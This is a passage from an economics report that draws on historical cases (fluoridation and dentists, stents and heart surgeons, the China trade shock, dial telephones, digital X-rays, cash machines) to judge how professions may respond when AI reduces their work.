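Other dentists may have changed specialty. The share of dentists who were general dentists fell from a base of about 94 percent, and specialists such as orthodontists, who straighten teeth, depend less on decay for work. Ho and Neidell suggest that some general dentists retrained, but the share would also fall if general dentists left and specialists stayed. Ho and Neidell found no significant change in part-time work or in the share of younger dentists.

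The design may understate the effects for two reasons. Fluoride helps children's teeth for decades, but the regression relates the number of dentists to fluoridation in the same year. And because nearly half of Americans had fluoridated water by 1974, the older regression method could include counties where dentists were still adjusting in the comparison group. Ho and Neidell did not measure how many hours of dental work disappeared, so their results can't give a labour supply elasticity. The results are better evidence of the ways dentists responded than of how much they would respond to a given loss of work.

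The study also cannot show what happened to dental training, because smaller graduating classes affect fluoridated and unfluoridated counties alike. American dental schools admitted about 6,300 first-year students in the late 1970s and about 4,000 by the end of the 1980s. Six schools closed between 1986 and 1993. Less tooth decay was one reason for the contraction, but tuition was also rising, and the federal money that had paid for much of the schools' earlier expansion had run out.

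### Why entry overshoots

Students choose a career based on the current job market but start work years later. In a hypothetical profession of 1,000 people, 30 retire and 30 graduate each year, and training takes seven years. Demand then falls by 20 jobs a year for five years and stays at the lower level. Students see few vacancies, so only 10 a year start training until the fall ends.

| Years | Vacancies a year | Graduates a year | Difference |
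|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 10 | 30 | 20 too many |
| 6–7 | 30 | 30 | none |
| 8–12 | 30 | 10 | 20 too few |

Demand is stable from year 6, but the shortage of graduates begins in year 8 and lasts five years. If the 100 surplus graduates from the first five years waited in temporary posts, they can fill the later vacancies, and patients or customers won't notice the shortage. If they left for other careers, the profession ends up 100 people short, or 11 percent of the 900 it needs.

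Heart surgery followed the first half of this pattern closely. The decline in bypass rates had slowed by about 2009, but a fifth of training places were still empty in 2012. The specialty avoided the shortage because established surgeons worked longer, and because most trainees chose it after five years of general surgery, so new recruits could qualify within two or three years. The 2009 forecast of a shortage may also have helped by attracting recruits. Its senior author, Irving Kron, said that leaders wanted to tell people surgeons were needed. Professions that select their members at 18 and train them for a decade have less time to correct a predicted shortage.

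### How closely a rival procedure resembles AI

Patients whose operations were cancelled in April 2020 usually still needed them in June, whereas patients who received stents often never needed a bypass. AI that takes over a task would resemble the stent, because the work would not come back. Stents also drew patients who would not otherwise have had surgery. Similarly, AI may take the extra orders that a lower price brings, which the conversion formula counts as work for the profession.

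The heart surgeons had advantages that a profession facing AI may lack. Each cardiologist who placed stents needed years of training, whereas software can spread to every hospital at once. Stents replaced one operation, and valve and lung surgery were unaffected for years. David Ross, a Canadian surgeon quoted in CMAJ, said the episode showed "the danger of a specialty relying on 1 operation". An AI system that improved at several of a profession's services together would leave its members fewer other services to turn to. Moving to the next county, as a dentist could, would not help if the same software were in use there.

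Surgeons kept a role even when doctors began replacing heart valves by catheter. According to Cerda, a physician writing for the Society of Thoracic Surgeons, aortic valve replacements among Medicare patients rose by nearly 60 percent between 2012 and 2019, partly because catheters let doctors treat people too frail for open surgery. Hospitals that offer the catheter procedure have a cardiac surgeon in the room and need one on staff for cases that catheters cannot treat.

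## Import competition and the workers and places it hit

There are few records of what happened to individual surgeons and dentists as their work shrank. Records are much better for American factory workers whose employers lost sales to Chinese imports in the 1990s and 2000s. Economists have used payroll and Social Security data to follow these workers for up to two decades, even when they changed industry, moved away or stopped working.

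### How the shock unfolded

In 1992 the Chinese government began opening the economy widely to foreign trade and investment. Workers moved from the countryside to cities, and private firms grew while inefficient state-owned ones shrank. China's share of the world's manufactured exports rose from 3.1 percent in 1991 to 17.6 percent in 2015 (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021, *On the Persistence of the China Shock*). Its exports to the United States grew faster after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and levelled off around 2010, so researchers can also see what happened after the shock stopped growing.

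American makers of the same goods lost orders, but EIG calculates that 82 percent of American workers had no measured exposure to competition from Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. About 5 percent, or 6 million people, worked in industries where Chinese imports rose by at least 15 percentage points as a share of output. In footwear, they rose by 77 points.

Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, and then American factories may be hiring too. To isolate the part of the rise caused by changes in China, Autor, Dorn and Hanson predict it using Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. They combine these figures with each area's earlier mix of industries to get a shift-share measure of local exposure.

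### Towns that lost their factories

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared 722 commuting zones, groups of counties where people live and work, from 1990 to 2007. Where Chinese imports rose by an extra $1,000 per worker over a decade, the share of working-age adults with a factory job fell by an extra 0.6 percentage points, and average weekly earnings in the area fell by about 0.75 percent. Average factory pay did not clearly fall, perhaps because plants laid off their least productive workers first. Pay fell in other local industries, where former factory workers were competing for jobs.

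Using data up to 2019, Autor and colleagues found that the differences between areas with more and less import competition had persisted, although economists had expected people to move away or find other work until those differences disappeared. Greater import competition reduced the share of adults in factory jobs by 1.54 percentage points, and the overall employment rate fell by 86 percent of that amount. Population fell only among immigrants and among American-born people aged 25 to 39. Areas with few graduates and a narrow range of industries did worst.

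Recovery was slow partly because the losses spread. In *Righting Globalization's Wrongs* (2026), Hanson explains that former factory workers spent less at local businesses and paid less for housing and in taxes. Incomes then fell among people who had never worked in a factory. Pittsburgh, often cited as a success, took more than a generation to rebuild its economy after its steel industry declined.

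### The workers who had been there

Data for an area combine people who stayed with people who arrived later. *Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Song, 2014) avoided this by using Social Security records to follow individual workers from 1992 to 2007. It compared manufacturing workers at the 75th percentile of industry exposure to import competition with those at the 25th. Over the 16 years, the more exposed workers' total earnings were lower by 46 percent of their initial annual pay.

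Lower-paid workers bore most of this loss. According to EIG, low-wage workers in highly exposed industries lost the equivalent of about 1.2 years of their initial earnings, while the highest-paid third lost essentially nothing. Better-paid workers left exposed firms early, but lower-paid workers tended to stay until a mass layoff pushed them into worse jobs or out of work.

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used payroll records from 2000 to 2019 to study areas and individuals together. The table shows the estimated effect of one standard deviation more exposure. The first three rows are percentages of the area's working-age population in 2000.

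| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age adults in work (percentage points) | −1.4 | about −1 |

The number of jobs more than recovered, but the employment rate did not, because the population grew faster than the number of jobs. Suppose 7,500 of an area's 10,000 working-age adults have jobs. If the area gains 210 jobs and its working-age population grows by 5 percent, the employment rate falls from 75 to 73.4 percent (7,710 of 10,500 adults).

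Autor and colleagues' main estimate of population growth is 5 percent, but it drops to 3 percent when they control for the area's earlier age structure or population growth. Their 2021 study instead found small population losses in some groups. The recovery in the number of jobs is therefore less certain than the lower employment rate, which both studies found.

Most of the new jobs went to people other than the original factory workers. These jobs were in clinics, schools, shops and restaurants, and typically paid less than the factories had. Women filled more than three quarters of them, and many went to immigrants and people who had been children in 2000, according to *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025). Most of the original workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, with slower pay growth. Few moved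 to other industries, and some stopped working. The original workers were also less likely to move to another area than similar workers in less exposed places.

Manufacturing shrank mainly because factories recruited fewer people. A drop in the number of young people starting factory work accounts for 56 percent of the decline from 2000 to 2019, so a forecast that counted only layoffs would have missed more than half of it. Heart surgery programmes also shrank because they had fewer recruits, but there students chose not to enter the field, whereas many factories were not replacing workers who retired.

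Employment in a profession, as in a place, can recover while the original workers remain worse off. If AI reduces the work of radiologists, employment in medical imaging might still recover as hospitals create new, lower-paid roles, but radiologists who trained before AI could be worse off for the rest of their careers. A profession's headcount and its current members' earnings therefore need separate forecasts.

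### Lost jobs or changed jobs

Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024) used confidential Census Bureau records to study the same shock in *The China Shock Revisited*. They agree that more exposed areas lost factory jobs, but they attribute about 40 percent of the loss to workplaces that stayed open and switched their main activity from manufacturing to services such as research, management and wholesale trade.

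Suppose a furniture company employs 60 people who make chairs and 40 who design and distribute them, all in one building. It starts importing the chairs, lays off the 60 and keeps the 40. The statistics then show 100 fewer manufacturing jobs and 40 more service jobs, although only 60 people lost their jobs.

Bloom and colleagues also found that the shift to services depended on local education. It was substantial on much of the West Coast and in large cities, where many people have degrees, and limited in much of the Midwest and the South. They estimate that this difference explains half of the gap in job growth between the two kinds of area from 1997 to 2007.

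Autor and colleagues reply that the workers did not move with the jobs. Many firms cut production in low-wage parts of the South and expanded design, management and marketing in well-educated areas elsewhere. The two findings are compatible because Bloom and colleagues count jobs at workplaces, which can show that a company replaced factory jobs with office jobs. Only records of individual workers can show whether the people who lost the factory jobs got the office jobs, and most did not.

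The two groups also differ on when the job losses stopped. In a 2019 version of their study, Bloom and colleagues found that imports caused large losses of factory jobs between 2000 and 2007 and none afterwards. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found losses still growing in 2019. Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions, since whether new imports after 2007 eliminated more jobs is separate from how long the earlier imports kept reducing employment. If a factory stops hiring after a shock, its workforce can keep shrinking for 20 years as people retire.

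### From exposed areas to a national total

These estimates do not directly give a national total because comparisons between areas miss any effect that all areas share, such as cheaper Chinese parts for manufacturers everywhere. Autor and colleagues state this limit. Critics at the think tank AEI argue that people have widely misread the research as measuring the overall effect of trade with China.

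To estimate a national total, economists use general-equilibrium models, which simulate all regions and industries together and let prices, trade and migration respond. *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, 2019) uses such a model and estimates that the China shock cost about 550,000 manufacturing jobs but left the country slightly better off overall. The table compares this result with estimates that scale up the differences between areas.

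| Estimate | Years | Share of the decline explained by Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) | 1990–2007 | About 25% of lost factory jobs |
| Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019) | 2000–2007 | 16% of lost factory jobs |
| Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) | 2000–2019 | 55% of the fall in the share of adults with factory jobs |

The estimates cover different years and measures, so they are easy to confuse but do not contradict each other. Rogelberg (2026), in *'The gains will be substantial'*, reports that China accounted for 59.3 percent of manufacturing job losses from 2001 to 2019. A 2025 essay by Autor and colleagues puts China's share at a quarter from 2000 to 2007 and equates this with 1.5 to 2 million jobs. But manufacturing lost about 3.4 million jobs in those years, and a quarter of that is fewer than 900,000. Bertrand (2021), commenting on the 2021 study, questioned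 how much of the national decline the shock explains, but accepted that it may have done lasting damage to the hardest-hit communities.

Models are better suited to estimating national totals and the savings consumers made on cheaper goods. They are less reliable for identifying who lost, because standard versions assume that workers adjust more easily than they did. Autor and colleagues calculate that these models produce only a quarter of the measured variation in income changes between areas. Even using high estimates of what shoppers saved, they find that average real income fell in a substantial share of areas.

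### What a layoff costs, and what retraining recovers

People who lose a long-held job earn less for many years, whatever the cause. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) studied Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with one employer. Those who lost their jobs when their firm was in trouble went on to earn about 25 percent less per year than they would have otherwise. Their earnings began to fall before they left, and even those who found work at similar firms had substantial losses.

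Later studies found that the earnings loss depends on when and where the layoff happens. Using national records, Davis and von Wachter (2011) found that men with at least three years in their job lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over the two decades after a mass layoff if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. Bertheau and colleagues (2023) found losses about three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal as in Denmark and Sweden.

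These losses are much larger than the 46 percent of a year's pay in the study of trade-exposed workers because that study's average includes people who never lost their jobs. A forecaster can relate the two kinds of estimate by multiplying the loss per laid-off worker by the share of workers laid off. If AI led employers to lay off 10 percent of a profession and each laid-off worker lost 1.4 years of pay, the average loss across the profession would be 0.14 years of pay, before counting any pay cuts for those who stayed.

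Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme created in 1962, offered retraining and extended unemployment benefits to people who had lost their jobs because of imports. Comparing its users with other unemployed people would be misleading, because more motivated people might be more likely to apply. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used a natural experiment instead. Government investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some approved more petitions than others. Cases were assigned to investigators almost at random, so workers whose cases went to lenient investigators could be fairly compared with the rest.

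Using records for about 300,000 workers, Hyman found that approval for Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for workers displaced by trade, raised a worker's total earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. That would recover half the loss of someone whose pay fell from $40,000 to $30,000 a year for the decade. But the yearly gain had faded to nothing by the tenth year. The estimate applies to workers whose approval depended on which investigator handled their case, and it comes from a period when other occupations were hiring. The programme stopped accepting new petitions in 2022, and it did not cover people who lost jobs to software alone.

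### How far the lesson reaches professions

About 60 percent of the workers most exposed to Chinese imports had a high school education or less, according to a podcast from EIG (2026). By contrast, most people in occupations where AI could do at least half of the tasks have a degree. These occupations employ 27 percent of the workforce, and 43 percent of the people in them are in the top third of earners. EIG expects these workers to adapt more easily because the best-paid factory workers lost almost nothing and because educated workers also did better after the Great Recession and the decline of coal.

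The evidence on the best-paid factory workers may not apply to professions, because import competition hit particular industries, while AI affects occupations across industries. An accountant at a shoe factory could do the same work for a hospital, so leaving the industry did little harm. But if AI does the accounts, the hospital needs fewer accountants too. The accountant would then be more like a sewing-machine operator, whose skills few growing employers wanted. Dentists could be even worse off, because their training is of little use outside dentistry. Forecasters should therefore consider how many employers would still want a professional's skills, not just education or past pay.

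Exposure to AI is also spread more evenly across the country than exposure to Chinese imports was. In the ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports, exposure was about 5.8 times the average, compared with only 1.2 times for AI. In an interview with Gardels, *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'*, Autor says that the United States has lost millions of clerical jobs without anyone calling it a shock, since "there is no clerical capital of America". When layoffs are spread out, towns are less likely to lose more jobs because local spending has fallen. The central bank can also respond to a national slump by cutting interest rates, which does little for a single town. But this does not show that a laid-off clerk loses less pay than a laid-off factory worker.

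Employers have more reason to welcome AI than they had to welcome Chinese imports. As Autor explains to Gardels, imports forced prices below what many American firms could match, while AI lets firms produce the same output with fewer inputs. The extra orders that came with lower import prices went to Chinese factories, but a firm that uses AI can win such orders itself. This advantage depends on who uses the software. A translation agency that adopts AI may gain customers, but if its clients use a translation program themselves, the agency loses orders much as the furniture makers did.

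In the 2025 study, one standard deviation of extra exposure reduced an area's factory jobs by about 13 percent over 19 years. If customers order no more than before, AI would need to raise output per hour by only 15 percent to reduce the need for labour by the same share. Workplace experiments already find gains of that size on single tasks. For a profession that expects its output per hour to double, the trade record is therefore evidence from a much smaller and slower loss of work than the one it may face.

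### What Autor and Hanson expect from AI

Autor rejects the idea that AI will repeat the trade shock. On a podcast hosted by Reid Hoffman, he said that AI would displace workers and might cause larger changes than trade did, because it affects job functions across industries and regions. Rogelberg contrasts this view with that of Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who thinks AI is following the same pattern as trade with China and finds that reassuring. Slok points out that national unemployment stayed low after 2001 and that inflation-adjusted manufacturing value added was 50 percent higher by 2024.

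Slok's figures are compatible with the evidence on factory workers, because a country can create more jobs than it loses while most of the people who lost the old ones never regain their earnings. Slok also cites radiology, where the number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10 percent in a decade despite AI. This suggests that early AI tools did not shrink the profession, but neither this case nor Chinese imports shows what happens when software can do most of a profession's work.

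Hanson believes economists in the 1990s underestimated how concentrated the losses would be, how long they would last, and how rarely older and less educated workers move. They assumed in their models that laid-off workers would shift into growing export industries, but the people who gained jobs were mostly not the ones who had lost them. Anyone who forecasts that displaced professionals will find new AI-related jobs should check this assumption, ideally by naming the jobs and estimating how many of the displaced could do them.

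Hanson notes that tariffs would not prevent job losses from AI, and favours subsidies for training and investment in distressed areas. Those subsidies would be less suitable if AI's job losses are spread across the country. Hanson also argues that immediate, generous help for displaced workers would have eased the trade shock. Such help could reach professionals displaced by AI wherever they live.

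By October 2026 Autor was also warning about how AI affects people who are still learning a job. *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'* (Lichtenberg 2026) quotes him as telling young professionals to "beware of the illusion of competence". The trade shock offers little guidance on this effect, because Chinese imports took work away from American factories but didn't change how new recruits learned the job.

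## Technologies that raised output per worker: telephone exchanges, digital X-rays and cash machines

Dial telephones, digital X-rays and cash machines let fewer people do the same work, while customers could still order more of it. They are therefore a more direct test than any trade shock of how a productivity gain converts into an equivalent fall in demand.

### Telephone operators and the dial

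In 1920 an operator connected most American phone calls by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Operators made up about 2 percent of employed American women, and most were young. Up to 40 percent left each year, so about 14 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 held the job at some point, as Feigenbaum and Gross estimate in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024).

Dial telephones let callers operate the switches at the exchange themselves. Engineers at AT&T, the dominant telephone company, expected dialling to cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 percent. The company would still need operators for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

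AT&T's regional companies automated their exchanges one city at a time, which created a natural experiment. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar factory town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross collected the dates from company archives and local newspapers and matched them to census records from 1910 to 1940. Among cities of up to 100,000 people, they compared the 261 that had switched by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that had not. The companies tended to switch larger cities first, so the comparison allows for different trends by city size. Because more than 90 percent of the cities had not switched by 1940, few comparisons are made against a city still adjusting to its own switch.

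The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched to automatic exchanges, and it did not recover. The phone companies usually raised their rates afterwards, citing the cost of the new equipment, so pass-through of savings to customers was zero or negative. By the conversion formula, the whole productivity gain should therefore have become lost work. The fall fits that prediction well when compared with the engineers' estimate of up to 80 percent.

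The national total hid most of this loss.

| | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AT&T's telephones with a dial | very few | 32% | 60% |
| Operators in the telephone industry | 134,600 | 182,000 | 152,700 |
| White American-born women aged 16–25 among them | 92,000 | 108,000 | 42,000 |
| All other operators | 42,000 | 74,000 | 110,000 |

The telephone industry employed 13 percent more operators in 1940 than in 1920 because the network had grown, but the number of young women in the job had more than halved. The Depression and longer schooling also reduced young women's employment in the 1930s, so automatic dialling does not explain the whole drop. Still, a forecaster who looked only at the total would have missed that young women were losing a common first job.

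### The operators ten years later

Most operators changed their surnames when they married, which makes them hard to find in the next census. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on the genealogy website FamilySearch to follow about 27,000 of them for ten years. They compared these women with operators in cities that had not switched, and with other working women of the same age and background in the same neighbourhood.

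Operators whose city switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, so about a third fewer stayed in the job than otherwise would have. Among women over 25, the gap was 12 to 14 points, and they were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Few of the displaced operators found other jobs in the telephone industry or at private switchboards.

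Operators who still had a job worked in occupations whose typical pay was about 5 percent lower than it would have been without the switch. Because this figure is based on typical pay, it misses any operator who earned less than others in her new occupation. A 1933 government survey provides more direct evidence. Of 78 displaced operators, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 worked elsewhere, but many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

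The effect was only 8 points, even though the technology removed most of the work, because most operators would have left within ten years anyway and the companies could shrink largely by not hiring. The operators over 25 are a better guide to what would happen to radiologists and dentists, who stay for decades.

### The women who would have become operators

Girls who reached working age after the switch found other jobs. The table shows how the jobs of working white American-born women aged 16 to 25 changed.

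| Occupation | Change per 1,000 working young women |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −15 |
| Restaurant workers | +8 |
| Typists and secretaries | +5 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +1 |

The share of young women in work did not measurably change. But the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, and the lost operator jobs had employed only 0.7 percent of all young women, so the data can't quite rule out that nothing replaced those jobs. Women in their early twenties often became secretaries, for similar pay. Teenagers more often went into restaurants, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 percent.

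Telephone calls did not get cheaper, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year, so savings on calls can't explain the new jobs. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross infer that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. But employment fell after the switch in cities that the early Depression hit hardest, and new jobs for young women were scarcer where factories, which mostly employed men, dominated the economy.

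Automatic telephone exchanges spread slowly, which gave the rest of the economy time to respond. Inventors had a working automatic exchange in the 1890s, and AT&T finished replacing its manual ones in 1978. In related work, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that operators were central to almost everything else AT&T did, so the firm had to reorganise its business around the new switches. Automation was also profitable only in larger markets until the equipment improved.

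### Digital X-rays

Radiologists used to read scans on sheets of film, which staff had to develop, file and fetch. In the 1990s and 2000s, hospitals replaced film with picture archiving and communication systems (PACS), which store scans as files that a doctor can open on any connected screen.

An often-repeated account of this change combines three figures. At Vancouver General Hospital, output per radiologist rose 27 percent for plain X-ray films and 98 percent for CT scans within a year. Imaging per insured American patient rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. The wait for an X-ray report on emergency patients who had already gone home fell from 76 hours to 38. The output and imaging figures come from different health systems, so they do not show that the same radiologists became faster and then received more work, although the combination may suggest it.

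St George's Hospital in London is a better test because one audit covers both its radiologists and its patients. In the three years after the hospital installed PACS in 2003, reporting times fell by 25 percent and patient episodes rose by 30 percent, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study quantifies report turnaround and productivity improvements under PACS*. The audit put the gain in output per radiologist at 18 percent, but the underlying numbers in AuntMinnie's *PACS boosts productivity, reporting times*, 336.6 films a month before and 406.9 after, give a gain of 21 percent. If each episode needed as many scans as before, the hospital needed about 7 percent more radiologist time than with film. The audit had no comparison hospital, though, and patient numbers may have risen for reasons unrelated to the speed of reports.

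Annual output per full-time American radiologist also rose between 1992 and 2007, by 70 percent in relative value units or 49 percent after an adjustment for time, according to AuntMinnie's *PACS drives 70% growth in radiologist productivity, study finds*. Procedures per radiologist rose by only 34 percent, so the average procedure had become more complex.

The comparison covers two dates fifteen years apart, so it picks up everything else that changed as well as the adoption of PACS, which the headline credits. Radiologists may have worked longer hours, and they read more scans when other doctors order more. Growth in orders can therefore raise measured productivity, and higher productivity can also lead to more orders. Adopting PACS did not guarantee a gain. Health Imaging's *PACS deployment powers productivity improvement* reports that researchers who tracked two hospitals from 1994 found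 a large increase in output at Massachusetts General and none at New York University's medical centre. Speech recognition software made no measurable difference.

Other factors also increased the number of scans in those years. CT and MRI machines became faster and more precise, so doctors could use them for more conditions. American doctors and hospitals usually earned a fee for every scan, and many doctors ordered scans partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Insured patients paid little of the price, so any increase in demand from digital imaging came mainly from quicker reports.

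In the American figures, demand for imaging grew faster than output per radiologist, whatever the reason. If the 60 percent growth in imaging per insured patient was steady, it came to about 26 percent in any four years. Between 2002–03 and 2006–07, the number of procedures per radiologist rose by 7 percent. The country would then have needed about 18 percent more radiologist time per insured patient, less whatever cardiologists and other doctors read themselves. A forecaster who assumed that orders would stay constant would have wrongly predicted that the productivity gain would reduce demand for radiologists' time.

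### Cash machines

Cash machines took over two of a bank teller's most common tasks, dispensing cash and accepting deposits. American banks installed them rapidly from the mid-1990s, yet the number of tellers held steady and even rose slightly, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a rising number of bank tellers* (2015), which uses data that Bessen assembled.

He argues that the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent, according to ATM Marketplace, a trade news site. Tellers also spent more time on work the machines could not do, such as advising customers and selling them other products.

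These figures allow a rough test of the conversion formula. If we count branches as the output, output per teller rose by 54 percent, or 43 log points, while the number of branches rose by 36 log points. If lower costs caused all of that growth, φε was 36/43, or 0.83. The formula then gives a 7 percent fall in teller jobs in urban branches, which matches the two published figures (1.43 × 13/20 = 0.93). So the implied φε in the best-known example of automation preserving jobs is slightly below the break-even point of 1, and the small rise in the national total must have come from elsewhere.

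Lower costs caused only part of the growth in branches. American states and the federal government happened to be removing limits on where banks could open branches during the same period, which helped maintain the number of tellers. If those changes account for half of the new branches in log terms, φε was only about 0.4, and cash machines alone would have cut teller jobs by 22 percent.

Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan show that the number of bank branches has been falling rapidly for the past decade, after nearly half a century of growth. The United States also has far fewer tellers now than in the mid-2000s. Customers who can pay bills and deposit cheques on a phone have less reason to visit a branch. Banks' decisions about branches also depend heavily on how cheaply they can keep deposits in each area, so technology was not the only cause.

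Transactions per branch fell by 37 percent between 2019 and 2023, according to Curinos' *Too Many Tellers Or Too Few Transactions?*, which uses the consultancy's own data. The number of branches also fell by about 10 percent, so total transactions fell by roughly 43 percent. The pandemic presumably sped up the change. In the quietest branches, a full-time teller handled about 40 transactions a day. Curinos sees little room for further staff cuts in open branches because they already have the minimum staff. Banks that want to save more have to close branches, so teller jobs can remain for a while as work disappears and then be lost several at a time.

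For tellers, online banking was much closer to a demand shock than to a productivity gain, because it let customers bank on their phones without a teller, as the stent let many patients do without a heart surgeon. The cash machine, by contrast, made tellers cheaper for banks to use.

### What a shrinking occupation costs its members

Economists chose to study telephone operators and bank tellers because their stories are striking. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans, Graetz, Hernnäs and Michaels, 2023) covers Swedish workers across the whole economy from 1986 to 2013. It compares people who started out in occupations that later lost at least a quarter of their jobs with similar people in other occupations, controlling for initial earnings and many other traits.

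In a commentary on the work of Schmidt and colleagues, the economist William Kerr reports that workers in declining occupations spent 2.1 percent fewer years in work over 28 years. They earned about 5 percent less over the period, a loss of about 1.4 years' pay, so their pay per year worked was about 3 percent lower. Workers who started at the bottom of their occupation's pay scale lost about 10 percent, much as the lowest-paid factory workers lost most from Chinese imports.

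These losses are modest, partly because the decline was slow. An occupation that loses a quarter of its jobs over 27 years shrinks by about 1 percent a year. If careers last 30 years, about 3 percent of members retire each year, so employers need not dismiss anybody. The same loss over five years would shrink the occupation by more than 5 percent a year, faster than its members retire. The Swedish estimates are therefore a reasonable central case for a profession that AI shrinks over a generation, and probably a lower limit for one that it shrinks within a few years.

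### A few tasks or all of them

Schmidt and colleagues looked for the same patterns in nearly two centuries of American inventions. They used language models to list the tasks of each census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010 and to summarise patents issued since 1836. A task counts as exposed to a patent when the two descriptions are unusually similar. For each occupation, they calculated the average exposure of its tasks and the variance of exposure across them, which they call concentration.

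Two hypothetical jobs with four tasks each show the difference. The numbers are the exposure of each task.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard operator | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Office manager | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The office manager can move effort to the other three tasks, but the operator has nowhere to move hers.

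A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average exposure reduced its employment growth by 11 to 13 percentage points over the following decade, relative to other occupations. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration, at the same average exposure, raised employment growth by 6 to 7 points. The effects of one decade's inventions kept growing for about fifty years. Like the comparisons between areas, these estimates do not give a national total.

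In their model, technology that affects the whole job reduces employment when ν (nu), which measures how easily machines replace people within a task, is larger than the elasticity of demand for the occupation's output. Schmidt and colleagues infer a value of 4.63 for ν from their census estimates and take a demand elasticity of 1.34 from earlier research.

A firm that replaces a clerk with software still has to pay for the software, so its costs fall by less than its use of labour. In this model, at unchanged pay, the price falls by 1/ν percent for each one percent rise in output per hour of human work. Pass-through is therefore 1/4.63, or about 0.22, and multiplying it by the elasticity of 1.34 gives a φε of about 0.29. Doubling output per hour then reduces the need for labour by 39 percent, whereas with full pass-through the same elasticity would mean more jobs. Forecasters who assume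 full pass-through should check how much of the saving on labour goes to the supplier of the technology.

Older workers lost the most. Over twenty years, a one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure reduced employment growth by 35 percentage points for people who were 46 to 65 at the start, and by 9 points for those who were 16 to 25. These estimates leave out concentration, and part of the older group's larger loss probably reflects earlier retirement. Telephone operators over 25 were likewise the most likely to stop working. This pattern suggests that forecasters should not assume that a fall in hiring due to AI will spare existing workers.

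The historical record is less reassuring for professions than for manual trades. Occupations whose cognitive tasks were more exposed to new technology gained jobs from 1910 to 1970 but lost them from 1960 to 2020, after computers arrived. Exposure of tasks that involve dealing with people had no measurable effect on jobs in either period.

Schmidt and colleagues then project the effects of AI by assuming that it fully replaces cognitive tasks that take less than a year to learn, that it half replaces those that take one to five years, and that the cost of AI falls by 14 percent a year. Under these assumptions, demand for the fifth of occupations with the most education falls by 0.65 percent a year relative to the fifth with the least, or about 6 percent over a decade. With another published measure of which tasks AI can do, the fall is 1.21 percent a year. The projection depends mostly on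 the assumption that AI is less able to replace tasks that take more experience, which the historical estimates do not test.

The method has other weaknesses. Kerr warns that language models may describe a nineteenth-century job with hindsight. A patent can also resemble a task without replacing the person who does it. An early calculating machine, for example, resembles accountants' work but probably helped them. The estimates are also close to zero for 1880 to 1920. Kerr's most useful objection is that a measure of tasks can miss a technology that removes the need for what an occupation produces. It would detect a better coal-cutting machine but not the solar panels that reduce demand for coal. It could also underestimate online banking's effect on tellers.

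### Why the outcomes differed

The share of the job that the technology replaced and the response of customers explain most of the difference between these cases.

| | What the technology replaced | Did customers order more? | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial telephones | Most of an operator's job | Not because of price, since rates usually rose | Young operators fell by 50–80% |
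| Digital imaging | Handling film, but not interpreting scans | Yes, partly for other reasons | Radiologists read more scans |
| Cash machines | Handling routine cash and deposits | Yes, with help from deregulation | Teller numbers held steady |
| Online banking | Many of the reasons to visit a branch | No, they used branches less | Branches and teller jobs fell |

The two factors also interact. When φε is below the break-even value of 1, job losses are much larger if the technology replaces a large share of the work. Suppose φε is 0.83, the upper estimate for cash machines. A technology that removes 35 percent of the labour per unit of output, as cash machines did in urban branches, then cuts jobs by 7 percent. One that removes 80 percent, as AT&T's engineers expected of dialling, cuts them by 24 percent. φε would also be less likely to stay at 0.83 in the second case, because the elasticity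 tends to fall as the price does.

A technology that at first replaces a small share of the work may later replace more of it, or a different technology may do so. A forecast of teller jobs made in 2005 from the record of the cash machine would have used sound data and still been wrong about the next twenty years. A forecast for radiologists runs the same risk if it relies on the years after digital images replaced film, when software moved the images but doctors still read them.

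## How pay rules, licensing and doctors' influence over demand shape the response

When a profession loses work, who bears the loss depends largely on how its members are paid, who is allowed to join, and how much demand they can create for their own services. American medicine is a good place to study all three because doctors there work under several kinds of contract, need a licence, and advise patients on which services to have.

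### Salaries, fees and shares of profit

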